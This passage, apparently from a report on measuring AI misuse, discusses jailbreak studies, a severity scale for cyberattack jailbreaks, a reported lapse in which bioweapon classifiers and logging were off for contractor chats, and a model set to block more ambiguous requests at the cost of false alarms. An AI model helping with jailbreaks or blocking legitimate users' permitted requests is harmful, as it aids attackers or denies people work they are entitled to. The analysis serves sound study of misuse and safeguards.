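Researchers can also study jailbreaks in logs of real conversations. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examines what it takes for a person to develop a jailbreak and, as its title indicates, reports limits on how complex jailbreaks become. Real users may therefore rely mostly on fairly simple methods, but these can still work, as Tay's users showed.

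Counting jailbreaks also gives trivial and dangerous ones equal weight. In 2026, Anthropic proposed a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak's level depends on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Its rating on the first criterion can change over time. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the software flaw Log4Shell would have been severe in December 2021, before anyone could look the flaw up. Today it would rate zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

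### What usage logs miss

Companies can count only the failures they detect, and their detection systems are sometimes off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 paid feedback workers had around 133 million exchanges with Claude through platforms on which the classifiers against biological weapons did not run. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging. An absence of recorded misuse would therefore not show that none occurred, and testing the classifiers themselves would not have revealed the fault.

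Logs can also be incomplete because users opt out. BlenderBot 3's users could untick a box to stop Meta from recording a conversation for research, so the public dataset leaves out those conversations. People who wanted to hide what they wrote may have been more likely to untick the box.

Intent is even harder to establish. A journalist looking for a story, a researcher running a test and a person who wants to cause harm may all send the same message. Anthropic acknowledges that cybersecurity professionals and criminals ask for many of the same things, and that the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission. A chatbot usually cannot verify either. For Claude Fable 5, the company chose to block more of these ambiguous requests than it had for earlier models, and accepted more false alarms. The blocked requests logged by such a system will include many from legitimate users,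 so the log is not a reliable count of attacks.

OpenAI reports that malicious users seldom keep to one platform and may use different AI models for different stages of an operation, so each company sees only part of what they do. When people download a model's weights and run it themselves, there is no central log of its use. Meta released the weights of the two smaller versions of BlenderBot 3 for download.

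Company reports that show little misuse are difficult to interpret. In September, Anthropic (2026) published a selection of its most notable misuse cases, and only one involved its Fable or Mythos models. In that case, someone had used a model's answers without permission to train another model. The safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have deterred or stopped other offenders, but offenders may equally have used a less protected model or escaped detection.
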